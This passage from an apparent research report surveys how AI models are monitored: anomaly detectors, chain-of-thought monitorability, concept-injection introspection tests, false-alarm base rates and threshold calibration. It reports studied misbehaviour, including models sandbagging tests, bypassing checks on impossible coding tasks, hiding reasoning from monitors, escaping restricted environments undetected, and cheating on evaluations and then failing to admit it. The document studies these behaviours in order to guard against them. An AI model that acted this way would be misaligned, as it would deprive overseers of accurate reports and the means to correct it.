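ARC replies first that a model restricted to familiar methods could still do a great deal of useful work, and second that an alarm can lead to closer inspection without anyone assuming that the case is harmful. It also suggests comparing two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. Their readings have the same cause if the diamond is safe, even if the defence was new, but not if a thief tampers with each sensor separately. ARC had largely set this idea aside until it had a better definition of an explanation.

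Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this objection in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained a guard model, which classifies conversations as safe or unsafe, and tested it on seven kinds of failure they had excluded from its training, including scheming, extreme flattery and lying about whether a tool had worked. They set its threshold so that it flagged 1% of familiar, safe conversations.

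| Monitor | Unforeseen failures caught | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With Mahalanobis distance and 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

The Mahalanobis distance caught six percentage points more of the failures than perplexity, which measures how surprising the text is to a language model. But it also flagged almost every harmless conversation in Swahili, a language missing from the normal examples. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to those examples removed most of the false alarms without reducing the number of failures caught.

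Feng and colleagues see this as evidence that developers can easily correct such errors. That is reasonable for a new language, which someone would notice quickly and could judge harmless. It is less reassuring for a service that receives many kinds of unfamiliar request, because someone would have to review each kind before correcting for it. Even after the correction, the monitor flagged Swahili conversations 7.6 times as often as intended.

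Chen and colleagues found a similar problem in six models with up to 26 billion parameters. One of their cluster-based detectors separated familiar safe responses from unsafe ones with AUROCs of 0.762 to 0.937. When they added two new kinds of harmless text, the range fell to 0.265–0.750. For three of the six models, the AUROC was below 0.5, meaning the detector usually scored unsafe responses as less anomalous than safe ones.

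They corrected this by adjusting the scores within each cluster, using 1% of the unsafe examples and 1% of the new harmless ones. The AUROCs rose to between 0.962 and 0.986. This is a large gain from few labels, but the detector then relied on examples of the problem. The labelled examples also came from the same sources as the test cases, so the result doesn't show how the detector would handle the next unfamiliar subject.

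Deciding what counts as the same reason is also difficult. If a model behaved well in training only because this served a hidden goal, it could later harm its users for the sake of the same goal. Its reason, described that broadly, would be the same in both cases. ARC hoped that a finer description would distinguish them, because the model's answers would vary with its beliefs about the world in training, but with its decisions about when to deceive later on. None of the experiments described here tested a model with a long-term goal of this kind.

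### What to expect with large current models

These studies used open models with at most 32 billion weights, and most of the anomalies were planted or came from existing collections of harmful text. None tested a leading commercial model or a hardware fault, so it is unknown whether these methods would detect silent data corruption.

The evidence on how model size affects monitoring is mixed. Feng and colleagues found that their monitors improved steadily as the underlying models grew from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Johnston and colleagues got worse results on Llama than on the less capable Mistral, although two models are too few to establish a trend. Keenan and colleagues leave the question open.

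When developers have labelled examples of a problem, a probe is usually a better choice than a detector fitted only to safe cases. On Gemma 4 26B, the largest model that Chen and colleagues tested, a probe caught 94% of unsafe cases at a 5% false-positive rate, while the best detector fitted only to safe cases caught 64%. Such a detector is most useful alongside a probe, for problems that the labelled examples don't cover.

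For a large model, current evidence supports using these detectors to select unusual cases for review, but not treating a normal score as proof that nothing is wrong. In Feng and colleagues' tests, the best combination missed 54% of unforeseen failures, and every monitor caught fewer than one in six of the deceptive tool calls.

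## Do a model's written reasoning and self-reports reveal its state?

A model's chain of thought and its answers to questions about itself are in ordinary language, so people can read them without access to the weights, but neither is a direct record of the model's computation.

### Why written reasoning can be informative

When a problem needs more dependent steps than a model has layers, the model has to write down intermediate results, and a monitor can read them. An agent that needed a long plan to get around a rule would probably have to write down part of that plan.

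On easier problems, as the filler-token experiments showed, the text may leave out what determined the answer. It may also give a plausible reason that had little effect on the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint statement by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, AISI and other organisations, recommends monitoring this text but warns that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and that the method may be fragile. Developers could weaken it unintentionally, for example by rewarding a model for shorter reasoning.

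A monitor doesn't need a complete account of a model's computation. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that skips "2 × 2 = 4" while writing out a long multiplication. A reader who knows that fact can still follow the text. Monitoring fails when the monitor can't fill in what the text omits or can't understand what it includes, as when the reasoning is in French and the monitor reads only English.

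### OpenAI's three kinds of test

Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study that OpenAI published in December 2025, measured how well a second model could predict a particular property of an agent's behaviour. To score the predictions, they needed cases where the right answer was known, and they obtained these in three ways:

- Intervention tests change something in the prompt and check whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer. In one test, the prompt warned the model that it would not be deployed if it showed advanced knowledge of cybersecurity. One chain of thought then included the words "So choose C to be wrong."
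- Process tests use problems with few valid solutions, such as a maths problem that requires a particular theorem. When the model answers correctly, the monitor looks for signs that it used one of those solutions.
- Outcome-property tests use tasks whose result reveals what the model did. If a programming task is impossible but the finished code passes every check, the model must have subverted the checks, and the monitor should find evidence of that decision.

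The team scored each monitor by multiplying its detection rate by its true-negative rate, the share of normal cases that it correctly leaves unflagged:

g-mean² = detection rate × true-negative rate.

A monitor that catches 80% of anomalies and wrongly flags 10% of normal cases scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0.

G-mean² allows fair comparisons between models that misbehave at different rates, but a high score doesn't guarantee a manageable number of false alarms. A monitor with a detection rate and a true-negative rate of 99% has a g-mean² of 0.98 however common misbehaviour is. If half of all cases are misbehaviour, 99% of its alarms are correct, but if only one case in 100 is misbehaviour, only 50% are correct.

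Intervention tests can also produce a misleading trend. Guan and colleagues ran each problem 30 times with the change and 30 times without it, and kept the problems where the expected behaviour became more common. Even if the change has no effect, chance will make roughly half the problems look affected, and the monitor is then marked down for missing an influence that wasn't there. In one training run, this made monitorability appear to fall. They later corrected the method by using 60% of the runs to select problems and the other 40% to calculate the score. With this correction, the later stages of that training run had too few affected problems for a reliable score.

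### What reasoning adds to a record of actions

Guan and colleagues used GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor and varied what it could read. It did moderately well when it could read only the agent's tool calls, their results and the final answer. It did much better with only the chain of thought, even though it couldn't see what the agent had done. It generally did best when it could read all of these.

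Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. A developer could therefore make monitoring easier by choosing a smaller model that reasons for longer to reach a similar level of ability, though this uses more computing power. The team also improved detection by asking the agent follow-up questions and giving the monitor the reasoning behind the agent's replies.

*Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) found that access to an agent's reasoning helps monitors more with some agents than with others. When agents carried out a hidden side task, access to GPT-5's reasoning raised the monitors' detection rate by more than 50 percentage points. The increase was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Monitors may have learned less from Claude's reasoning because they received only summaries of it, but they also caught Claude very often without any reasoning, which left less room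 for improvement.

Some kinds of misconduct are easier to detect from a model's actions alone than others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that many highly destructive actions are incriminating in themselves. Sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, is much harder to identify. A wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model gave it on purpose, so the model's reasoning may be the only text that reveals the difference.

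### The decline in 2026

In December 2025, Guan and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful answers, had not materially reduced monitorability. They saw no particular reason for worry in the trends they measured. Nine months later, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was substantially less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a version of the same tests.

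| What the monitor read | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning; the gap narrows as reasoning gets longer |
| Actions and final answers only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the drop in the first row occurred because Astra wrote less. Its reasoning was often short and sometimes empty, so the monitor had little to read. When both models wrote at length, the gap largely closed on several tests, but not all. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. On impossible programming tasks, Astra tended to describe a workaround as ordinary code organisation, whereas Sol more openly described it as bypassing a restriction. OpenAI doesn't regard this as clear evidence of deliberate concealment.

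Astra's higher scores for actions only partly reflect a real improvement. On two tests, its final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. On another, its score rose because it hid a violation less well than Sol did. Some of the remaining differences came from the monitor's errors in judging Sol.

Developers also want to know whether a model can control what its reasoning reveals. OpenAI previously found that models struggled to follow instructions about the form or content of their reasoning, even when told that someone was monitoring them, and that further training after the initial stage made them worse at it. Astra, however, got better at this during reinforcement learning. In AISI's tests, which OpenAI includes in the system card, Astra followed such instructions in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%.

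OpenAI doesn't yet know the cause. It is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the reasoning text directly, and quite confident that a change in the model's architecture did not cause the increase. The increase accompanied Astra's greater ability to solve problems without written working.

OpenAI also instructed Astra to misbehave and avoid detection. Monitors that read only its reasoning missed many more cases than they had with Sol, but monitors that also read its actions were much better at detecting sabotage. Sandbagging was detected so poorly that OpenAI concluded it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging. In one test, telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning made that reasoning less revealing, even without an instruction to hide anything.

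OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning needed for a difficult task inside text about something else. When a task required written reasoning, a monitor that could read everything could find it.

These tests show what a model can do when instructed. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to break security rules. AISI did not test whether Astra could evade monitors in practice. It found Astra's reasoning generally understandable but compressed, with more unclear phrases than in earlier models.

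AISI has since found a similar trend in other models, in some respects faster than Taylor and colleagues had expected. In a simulated test described by 凤凰网, recent models were more likely than earlier ones to break out of a restricted environment without alerting a monitor that had access only to their actions. They were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figure for how often this happens in ordinary use.

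### Testing self-reports with concept injection

An operator could also ask a model whether anything is wrong, but the answer is hard to check because usually nobody knows the model's true state. To get an answer they can check, researchers use concept injection, which makes a known change to that state. They add a concept vector, like the one for "aquariums", to the model's activations at a chosen layer and strength. They tell the model that this may happen and ask whether it detects an injected thought. In control trials, they ask the same question but add nothing. If the model answers yes equally often in both, its answers carry no information about the injection.

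In one of Lindsey's trials, the vector represented text in capital letters. Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed what appeared to be an injected thought, and related it to loudness or shouting. In the matching control trial, it reported nothing. At the best layer and injection strength, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, and some other Claude models did so less often.

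Lindsey sets four conditions for calling such an answer introspective:

- The description is accurate.
- It depends on the state it describes, so a different state would have produced a different description.
- The model did not work it out by reading its own earlier text.
- The model internally registered something about the state before putting it into words.

The last condition excludes reports that are simple reflexes. Suppose a researcher adds a vector for "love" and asks the model what it is thinking about. The model might write "I am thinking about love" only because the vector made the word "love" more likely. Asking whether the model notices an unexpected thought is a better test, because the vector does not directly favour the answer "yes". Lindsey considers the evidence for this condition indirect.

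Opus 4.1 also reported the injection at the start of its reply, before the vector had changed the text in a way that could have revealed it. But researchers can check only whether the model detected the injection and named the concept correctly. The model may have invented further details, such as that the thought felt "overly intense".

Another of Lindsey's experiments shows that a self-report can depend on the model's internal state and still be false. He placed the word "bread" in the model's reply, where it made no sense, and asked whether the model had meant to write it. Normally the model called it an accident. When he added a "bread" vector to the activations from before that word, the model called it intentional. This answer drew on the model's earlier activations, as a good self-report should, but it was false because Lindsey had altered them.

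### How much the question matters

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could detect an injection after it had ended. They added a vector while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first part of a conversation, then removed the vector before asking the model about the injection. The text of that first part was fixed in advance, so the injection left a trace only in the cached values, and the model couldn't infer it from unusual wording.

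When the model was asked only whether a concept had been injected, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When it was also given the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how it might access earlier activations, the probabilities rose to 39.9% and 0.8%. The information was in the model in both cases, but it almost never affected the answer to the simpler question.

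The team used the logit lens to see where the information was lost. With some prompts, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62 of the model's 64, then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. A developer reading those earlier layers could have detected an injection even when the model's final answer was that there was none.

Small changes to the prompt had large effects. Across 24 combinations of question and background text, accuracy ranged from 50.1%, about chance, to 84%. The best result came from combining a vague question about whether some concept seemed especially prominent with meaningless filler text. On Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, so the model was more likely to report an injection when there had been none than when there had been one. A question that works well on one model may therefore not work on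 another.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) looked mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B for the parts that produce these reports. It found that one group of features responds to an injection and suppresses a second group, which otherwise makes the model answer "no". Naming the concept depends on largely separate parts in later layers, so a model may detect that something is unusual without identifying it.

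The ability was missing before post-training, the stage that turns a model trained to continue text into an assistant. In another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, it appeared after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. But post-training may also teach models to deny having thoughts or internal states. When the team removed the direction associated with refusing requests from Gemma's activations, detection rose about sixfold, with some added false positives.

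| Model and condition | Study | "Yes" after injection | "Yes" without injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, simple question | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Qwen 32B, with explanatory document | Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | 39.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 27B before post-training | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | 39.5–41.7% | 42.3% |
| Gemma 27B after post-training | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | 10.8% | 0.0% |
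| Gemma 27B, refusal direction removed | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The second and third rows show why the control trials are necessary. Both versions of Gemma answered yes after about 40% of injections, but the version before post-training did so just as often when nothing had been injected.

### Is the model introspecting, guessing or reacting to a disturbance?

These results could have explanations other than introspection. The model might be guessing, or adding a large vector might disrupt it enough to make it more likely to answer "yes" to any question.

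Guessing can't explain a detection rate far above the false-positive rate. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested for a general bias towards "yes" by asking unrelated questions after the injection. Answers to simple factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points. But answers to questions based on common misconceptions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points, and in several conditions by more than the answers about injection did. The vector therefore affects uncertain answers more generally, which may account for part of the result.

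Random noise of the same size as a concept vector produced almost no extra "yes" answers. The model could also identify which of nine concepts had been injected, which a general disturbance would not have enabled it to do. With the best combination of prompts, its answers gave 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.17 (log₂ 9). Its accuracy ranged from 99.9% for "programming" to zero for "cats" and "bread".

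The evidence from Gemma is closer to the sceptic's view. The features behind detection respond to changes in many different directions, much like an anomaly detector. In 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the vector from one concept to the other and its exact opposite both triggered a report. This rules out the simplest explanation, that injected vectors point in a single direction that means "yes", but it doesn't show that the model understands what has happened to it.

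A general disturbance detector would be useful in itself for monitoring, but these experiments give little reason to rely on one. A silent hardware error probably resembles random noise more than a concept vector, and Qwen hardly reacted to noise. Qwen also could not tell what kind of change had occurred, since it did about as well when the question wrongly stated that someone had fine-tuned its weights. An operator would most likely ask a model only whether it notices anything unusual. When Gemma was asked this, with no mention of injections, it detected fewer of them and raised more false alarms.

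Lindsey also warns that injection puts a model in an unnatural situation. None of the three studies tested whether a model can detect an ordinary fault or an unauthorised update.

### Asking a model whether it cheated

A model's answers about its past actions are easier to check because they can be compared with a log. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported what models said after they had tried to cheat in cybersecurity tests, such as by searching the internet for solutions or attacking a system outside the task. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*, the study covered five models with 475 runs each. All five cheated in some runs without being prompted to.

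When asked whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited, the models did not consistently mention the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes a model reported the action accurately but called it permitted. AISI suggests that the model may have genuinely misunderstood the rules. Asking a model what it did can therefore get a different answer from asking whether it broke a rule, and only the answer about what it did can be checked against a log.

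The models' written reasoning often did not mention the cheating. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much to reason before each action, rarely wrote any reasoning for the step that broke the rules. In other cases, a model considered in writing whether an action would count as cheating, then did it anyway. A monitor could have intervened if it read that reasoning in time, but might have detected nothing if it waited for the model to confess.

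### What a denial, an admission and silence are worth

A model's denial is weak evidence that nothing is wrong if the model would usually deny a problem even when there was one. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 50% chance that someone has injected a concept into Qwen. If Qwen answers "no" to the simple question, that chance stays at essentially 50%. If it answers "no" when given the explanatory document, the chance falls only to about 38%, because the model still misses 60% of injections. Based on AISI's evidence, a denial of misconduct is similarly weak, and weaker still if the model has reason to expect that the truth would count against it.

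An admission can be much stronger evidence. In the same example, "yes" raises the chance of an injection from 50% to 98% with the explanatory document, but only to 60% with the simple question. The answer's value depends on the false-positive rate for that model and wording. AISI did not report how often models that had followed the rules falsely confessed, so we can't calculate a comparable figure for cheating from its results. A specific admission still shows an investigator where to look. If an agent says it changed a file, the investigator can check the file's history. Admissions about motives can't be checked this way, and the "bread" experiment shows that they can be wrong.

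A chain of thought that shows nothing unusual is weak evidence that nothing is wrong if the model could have done the same thing without writing anything down. It is stronger evidence if the task required long written reasoning and the monitor read all of it. A developer can estimate which case applies by running the model on similar tasks with reasoning switched off. By this test, a chain of thought that shows nothing unusual is reassuring on fewer tasks for Astra than for earlier models.

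Outsiders also have to check whether they received the reasoning at all. During AISI's tests of Astra, OpenAI's service failed to return up to 80% of reasoning summaries on long simulated cyber tasks. A monitor should record a missing summary as missing data, since the model may have written full reasoning that was never returned.

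## How reliable must a signal be before it can raise an alarm?

When anomalies are rare, even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. How reliable the monitor must be therefore depends on how rare the anomalies are and on what the operator does after each alarm.

### Base rates

Suppose an operator runs a million agent sessions, of which 100 are anomalous. A monitor that detects 90% of the anomalous sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the normal ones would raise 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. If each alarm took five minutes to review, reviewers would spend about 840 hours to find the 90 anomalies.

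Precision is the share of alarms that are real. If π is the base rate (the share of all cases that are anomalous), *d* the detection rate and *p* the false-positive rate, then

precision = π*d* / (π*d* + (1 − π)*p*).

For half of the alarms to be real, the two terms in the denominator must be equal. With one anomaly in 10,000 sessions, that requires a false-positive rate of about 0.009%, less than a hundredth of this monitor's. Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely help, because it would add only ten true alarms and leave nearly 10,000 false ones.

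Published tests rarely reflect how uncommon attacks are in deployment. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or other anomalies made up 16–86% of the test cases. In their own experiments, a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 caught 77% of attacks and flagged 19% of normal sessions. If 2% of sessions were attacks, only 7.6% of its alarms would be real. If 0.1% were attacks, only 0.4% of its alarms would be real.

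The choice of harmless sessions also had a large effect, with the same detector flagging 12% of ordinary ones but 39% of those chosen to be difficult. If 2% of all sessions were attacks, its precision would be 11.7% if the harmless sessions were all ordinary and 3.9% if they were all difficult.

Snowflake, a cloud data company, also got mostly false alarms from a detector for people who use AI agents for cyberattacks or other unauthorised activity. It reviewed 610 internal sessions that the detector had flagged, confirmed 21 cases, listed two more as candidates and needed more context for 26. The other 561 were authorised engineering or security work, such as permission checks, that involved steps similar to an attack. The confirmed cases made up 3.4% of the flagged sessions, or 8% even if all 28 open cases proved real. Snowflake warns that this is not a measure of accuracy in production.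 The number of cases the detector missed is also unknown, because the team reviewed only flagged sessions.

Low precision is acceptable when checking an alarm takes little effort. In the million-session example, an alarm multiplies the odds of an anomaly by *d*/*p* = 90, from about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 111. In a cascade like the one tested for Gemini, the second monitor would check about 10,000 sessions instead of a million, and those would include 90% of the anomalies. But odds of 1 in 111 would be a poor reason to shut down a customer's agent.

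An operator who wants to act on alarms directly needs much higher precision. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict harmful behaviour before it happens, required a detection rate of at least 75% and a precision of at least 70% when 8% of cases were harmful. A monitor that caught exactly 75% of the harmful cases would need a false-positive rate of at most 2.8%. The paper reports that no model it tested met both requirements.

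### False alarms add up over a task

A monitor that checks every step of a task has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each of *n* independent checks has a false-positive rate *p*, the chance that none raises a false alarm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23% over five checks, 40% over ten and 64% over twenty. To keep that chance at 5% for a whole task with ten checks, the operator would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% per check.

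Checks within a task are rarely independent, because they share much of the same text. Gao shows that without independence, if each of *n* checks has a false-positive rate of *p*, the share of tasks with a false alarm can be anywhere from *p*, when all the false alarms fall on the same tasks, to *np* (or 100%, if that is lower), when they never coincide. An operator therefore can't work out how many tasks the monitor will interrupt from a false-positive rate measured on single steps.

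*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) tested a probe in simulated workplaces where one agent repeatedly asked another for a secret, such as an access token, that the second agent's operator had told it not to share. The probe read the second agent's activations each time the software called the model, before the model wrote anything. When the second agent ran on the open model Qwen3-32B, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaks, but it also flagged 5.5% of calls in conversations where the agent never shared the secret.

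Those conversations had a median of 23 calls. Independent checks with a 5% false-positive rate would raise at least one false alarm in 69% of conversations. The actual figure was 59%, because the false alarms tended to cluster in the same conversations. Stopping the agent at every alarm would have interrupted most of the conversations in which it kept the secret.

Raghav then raised the threshold until only about one in 20 harmless conversations had an alarm. At that setting, the probe caught the first leak in 10 of the 38 leaking conversations. This result is somewhat optimistic because Raghav chose the threshold using the test conversations. A threshold chosen on the conversations used to train the probe would have raised an alarm in 29% of the harmless conversations instead of 5%.

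### How many normal cases does a threshold need?

An operator calibrates an alarm threshold by scoring a sample of normal cases and picking a value that few of them exceed. A small sample may contain no unusually high scores, and the threshold will then be too low and cause more false alarms than intended.

Suppose the operator wants a false-positive rate of at most 5% and sets the threshold at the highest score among *m* independent normal cases. The true rate can exceed 5% only if none of the *m* cases came from the top 5% of normal scores. Each case has a 95% chance of falling outside that group, so the chance that all of them do is 0.95ᵐ. To be 95% confident in the threshold, the operator needs

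0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05, or *m* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4.

The minimum is therefore 59 cases. The same calculation gives 29 cases for a 10% limit, 299 for a 1% limit, and about 33,000 for the 0.009% limit that the million-session example required.

A threshold based on the minimum number of cases, 59, is usually stricter than necessary. On average, only 1 in 60 normal cases (1.7%) would score above the highest of the 59, so the monitor may miss anomalies that it could catch with a threshold closer to the 5% limit. With more cases, the operator can safely choose a lower threshold. Under Gao's method, it can be the second-highest score from 100 cases or the twelfth-highest from 372.

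These cases must come from the same kind of work that the monitor will check later. They must also be independent, so ten attempts at one task do not count as ten cases. The calculation does not measure the detection rate, so a monitor can meet its false-alarm limit and still catch no anomalies.

Some monitors can't meet a strict limit on false positives, no matter how many cases the operator collects. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that this happens when a monitor gives many normal cases its highest possible score. If a language model rates sessions from 0 to 10 and gives 1% of normal sessions a 10, any threshold that flags anything will have a false-positive rate of at least 1%.

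### Gao's audit of four settings

Gao tested whether monitors with good AUROCs could also be used to raise alarms. Gao compared monitors that used activations, visible text or both, and set thresholds for false-positive rates of 5% and 10% with 95% confidence. The table shows results for the main activation monitor in each setting.

| Setting | What the monitor predicts | Normal cases for calibration | AUROC | Detection rate (false-positive rate), 5% limit | Detection rate (false-positive rate), 10% limit |
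|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Whether a request is high-stakes | 69 | 0.945 | 50.0% (1.0%) | 64.6% (2.0%) |
| LASR | Whether a model will refuse a request | 372 | 0.934 | 71.9% (1.8%) | 77.8% (8.7%) |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent will follow an injected instruction | 100 | 0.803 | 5.3% (0%) | 52.6% (18.7%) |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Whether a browser agent will fail its task | 23 | 0.874 | No threshold possible | No threshold possible |

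Adding activations to the text monitor raised detection at the 5% limit from 38% to 64% on Models Under Pressure and from 61% to 72% on LASR. But no monitor reached the 80% detection rate that Gao had required at both limits.

The monitor mentioned earlier, which averaged activations over the whole request, was tested on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which an attacker has planted instructions in a tool's output. It had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% limit. The main monitor, which used only the last token, caught two.

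This is partly because the AUROC compared individual attempts, while the alarm rates applied to whole cases, with an agent making ten attempts at each. A case counted as a false alarm if any of its safe attempts scored above the threshold, and as a detection if any unsafe attempt did. A single high-scoring safe attempt could therefore determine a whole case's score in calibration, which pushed the threshold up.

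A high AUROC can also hide poor detection at low false positive rates. Suppose 5% of normal cases score higher than every anomaly and the other 95% score lower. The AUROC is 0.95, but any threshold that flags fewer than 5% of normal cases catches no anomalies.

At the 10% limit, the main AgentDojo monitor failed in a different way. It flagged 14 of 75 normal cases (18.7%), although its threshold should have kept the rate below 10%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, a rate this high would have occurred only about 0.17% of the time. The test tasks probably differed from the calibration tasks in some way that affected the scores, and a larger calibration sample of the same kind would not have fixed that.

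On ST-WebAgentBench, the monitor had a good AUROC, but 23 independent normal cases were too few to set a threshold for either limit, so it raised no alarms. An operator who recorded a false-positive rate of zero would mistake a monitor that was effectively switched off for an accurate one.

The results also depended on the number of attempts per case. At the 5% limit, the AgentDojo text monitor caught 5 of 14 positive cases with one attempt per case, but only 2 of 38 with ten. An operator whose agents retry failed tasks would need to calibrate the monitor on tasks with the same number of retries.

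The audit is too small to show that activation monitors generally fail. AgentDojo had 38 positive cases, two short of the 40 Gao had planned, and both agent tests used a single layer of one model with 7 billion weights. Training a monitor for low false-positive rates may help. On LASR, this lowered the AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised detection at the 10% false-positive limit from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. However, training for the 5% limit lowered detection from 71.9% to 57.4%.

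### What a model update does to a monitor

A probe depends on how one version of a model represents information. Suppose the probe's weights are **w** = (1, 0) and a harmful request produces the activation (3, 0), for a score of 3. If an update to the model makes the same request produce (0, 3), the score falls to 0, even though the activation still contains the information.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested how often this happens. Duan trained probes on two open models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse, then updated the models without changing the probes. The study compared 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer, update and training run.

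Quantization lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of the 840 quantized combinations, and never to below 0.70. Fine-tuning lowered it by at least 0.05 in 43–54% of combinations, depending on the method, and left it below 0.70 in about 14%. The worst results came from fine-tuning a model that was already quantized. Probes for personal information had large drops in 57% of all combinations, compared with 8% for the refusal probes.

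In 42 combinations, Duan trained new probes on the updated models and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. This suggests that fine-tuning had moved the relevant information to a different direction in the activations without removing it.

Duan also tested a repair that needs no labelled examples. It runs the old and new models on the same prompts and calculates a matrix *A* that converts the new activations **h**′ into approximations of the old ones. The old probe then scores *A***h**′. Of the 216 combinations tested, 111 needed repair, and the method repaired all of them. A repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC above 0.70, which is a fairly lenient standard. But the probes for personal information, which had degraded most, returned almost exactly to their original level.

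A probe can also keep a good AUROC while its threshold stops giving the intended false-positive rate. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the model with a later version. In the worst case, an update that turned a Mistral base model into an assistant raised the false-positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%, while the AUROC fell by only 0.0058. In the million-session example, the same change would increase false alarms from about 10,000 to about 151,000.

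An update that shifts all the scores together can raise the false alarm rate without changing the AUROC. If normal scores follow a Gaussian distribution, a threshold that 1% of normal cases exceed is 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If an update raises every score by one standard deviation, the threshold is only 1.33 standard deviations above the new average, and 9.2% of normal cases exceed it. The AUROC stays the same because anomalies still rank above normal cases as often as before.

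Missed detections are harder for users to notice than false alarms. When Shire and Kim moved from one version of Mistral's assistant to the next, the detection rate fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while the AUROC barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973. An operator would have seen fewer false alarms and might have taken this for an improvement.

The false-positive rate at least doubled in 8 of the first 9 tests, most of which turned a base model into an assistant. In a second set of 9, which mostly compared versions or training stages of existing assistants, the rate at least doubled in two and at least halved in one. The two sets also used different prompt formats, so we can't tell from these results which kind of update is riskier. None of the 18 probes counted as stale by Duan's AUROC criteria.

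The simplest repair was to run 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the new model and set the threshold again. In the first set of tests, this brought the false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target, but it didn't always restore the old detection rate. For the Mistral update with the largest rise in false alarms, the probe detected 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after the repair.

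Realignment was less effective for this problem. With one of the two ways of calculating the matrix, the false-positive rate was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all nine tests of each set. An operator who realigns a probe should therefore measure its false-positive rate on the new model and reset the threshold if necessary.

The stored prompts need protection from tampering. When the researchers contaminated 1% of them, the reset threshold caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. They also showed that someone who controls an update can sometimes reduce detection of one category of harm without changing the overall figures. They detected these cases with a separate set of labelled harmful prompts, but they designed this check after seeing the attack.

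Thresholds can fail without an update if the agents' work changes. When Abbasi and colleagues tested their detector on agents working in an unfamiliar field with entirely new tools, its false-positive rate rose from 12–32% to 50–72%. Detectors trained on one collection of attacks did no better than chance on another, with AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.52. A language model that followed published instructions, without training on either collection, reached 0.93. If it used its standard decision rule and the attack rate were 2%, about 10% of its alarms would be real attacks with an open Llama model, and 32% with Claude Sonnet 5.5.

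### When do two signals help?

An operator with two monitors can raise an alarm only when both flag a case, or whenever either one does. Requiring both reduces false alarms but misses more anomalies, and accepting either does the reverse. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that requiring both helps when the monitors' false alarms are unrelated, and accepting either helps when their misses are unrelated.

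If two monitors make independent errors, the operator can multiply their error rates. Suppose each has a false-positive rate of 1% and detects 90% of anomalies. If both must flag a case to raise an alarm, the false-positive rate falls to 0.01%, but they detect 81% of anomalies. If either can raise the alarm, they miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of anomalies, but the false-positive rate rises to 1.99%.

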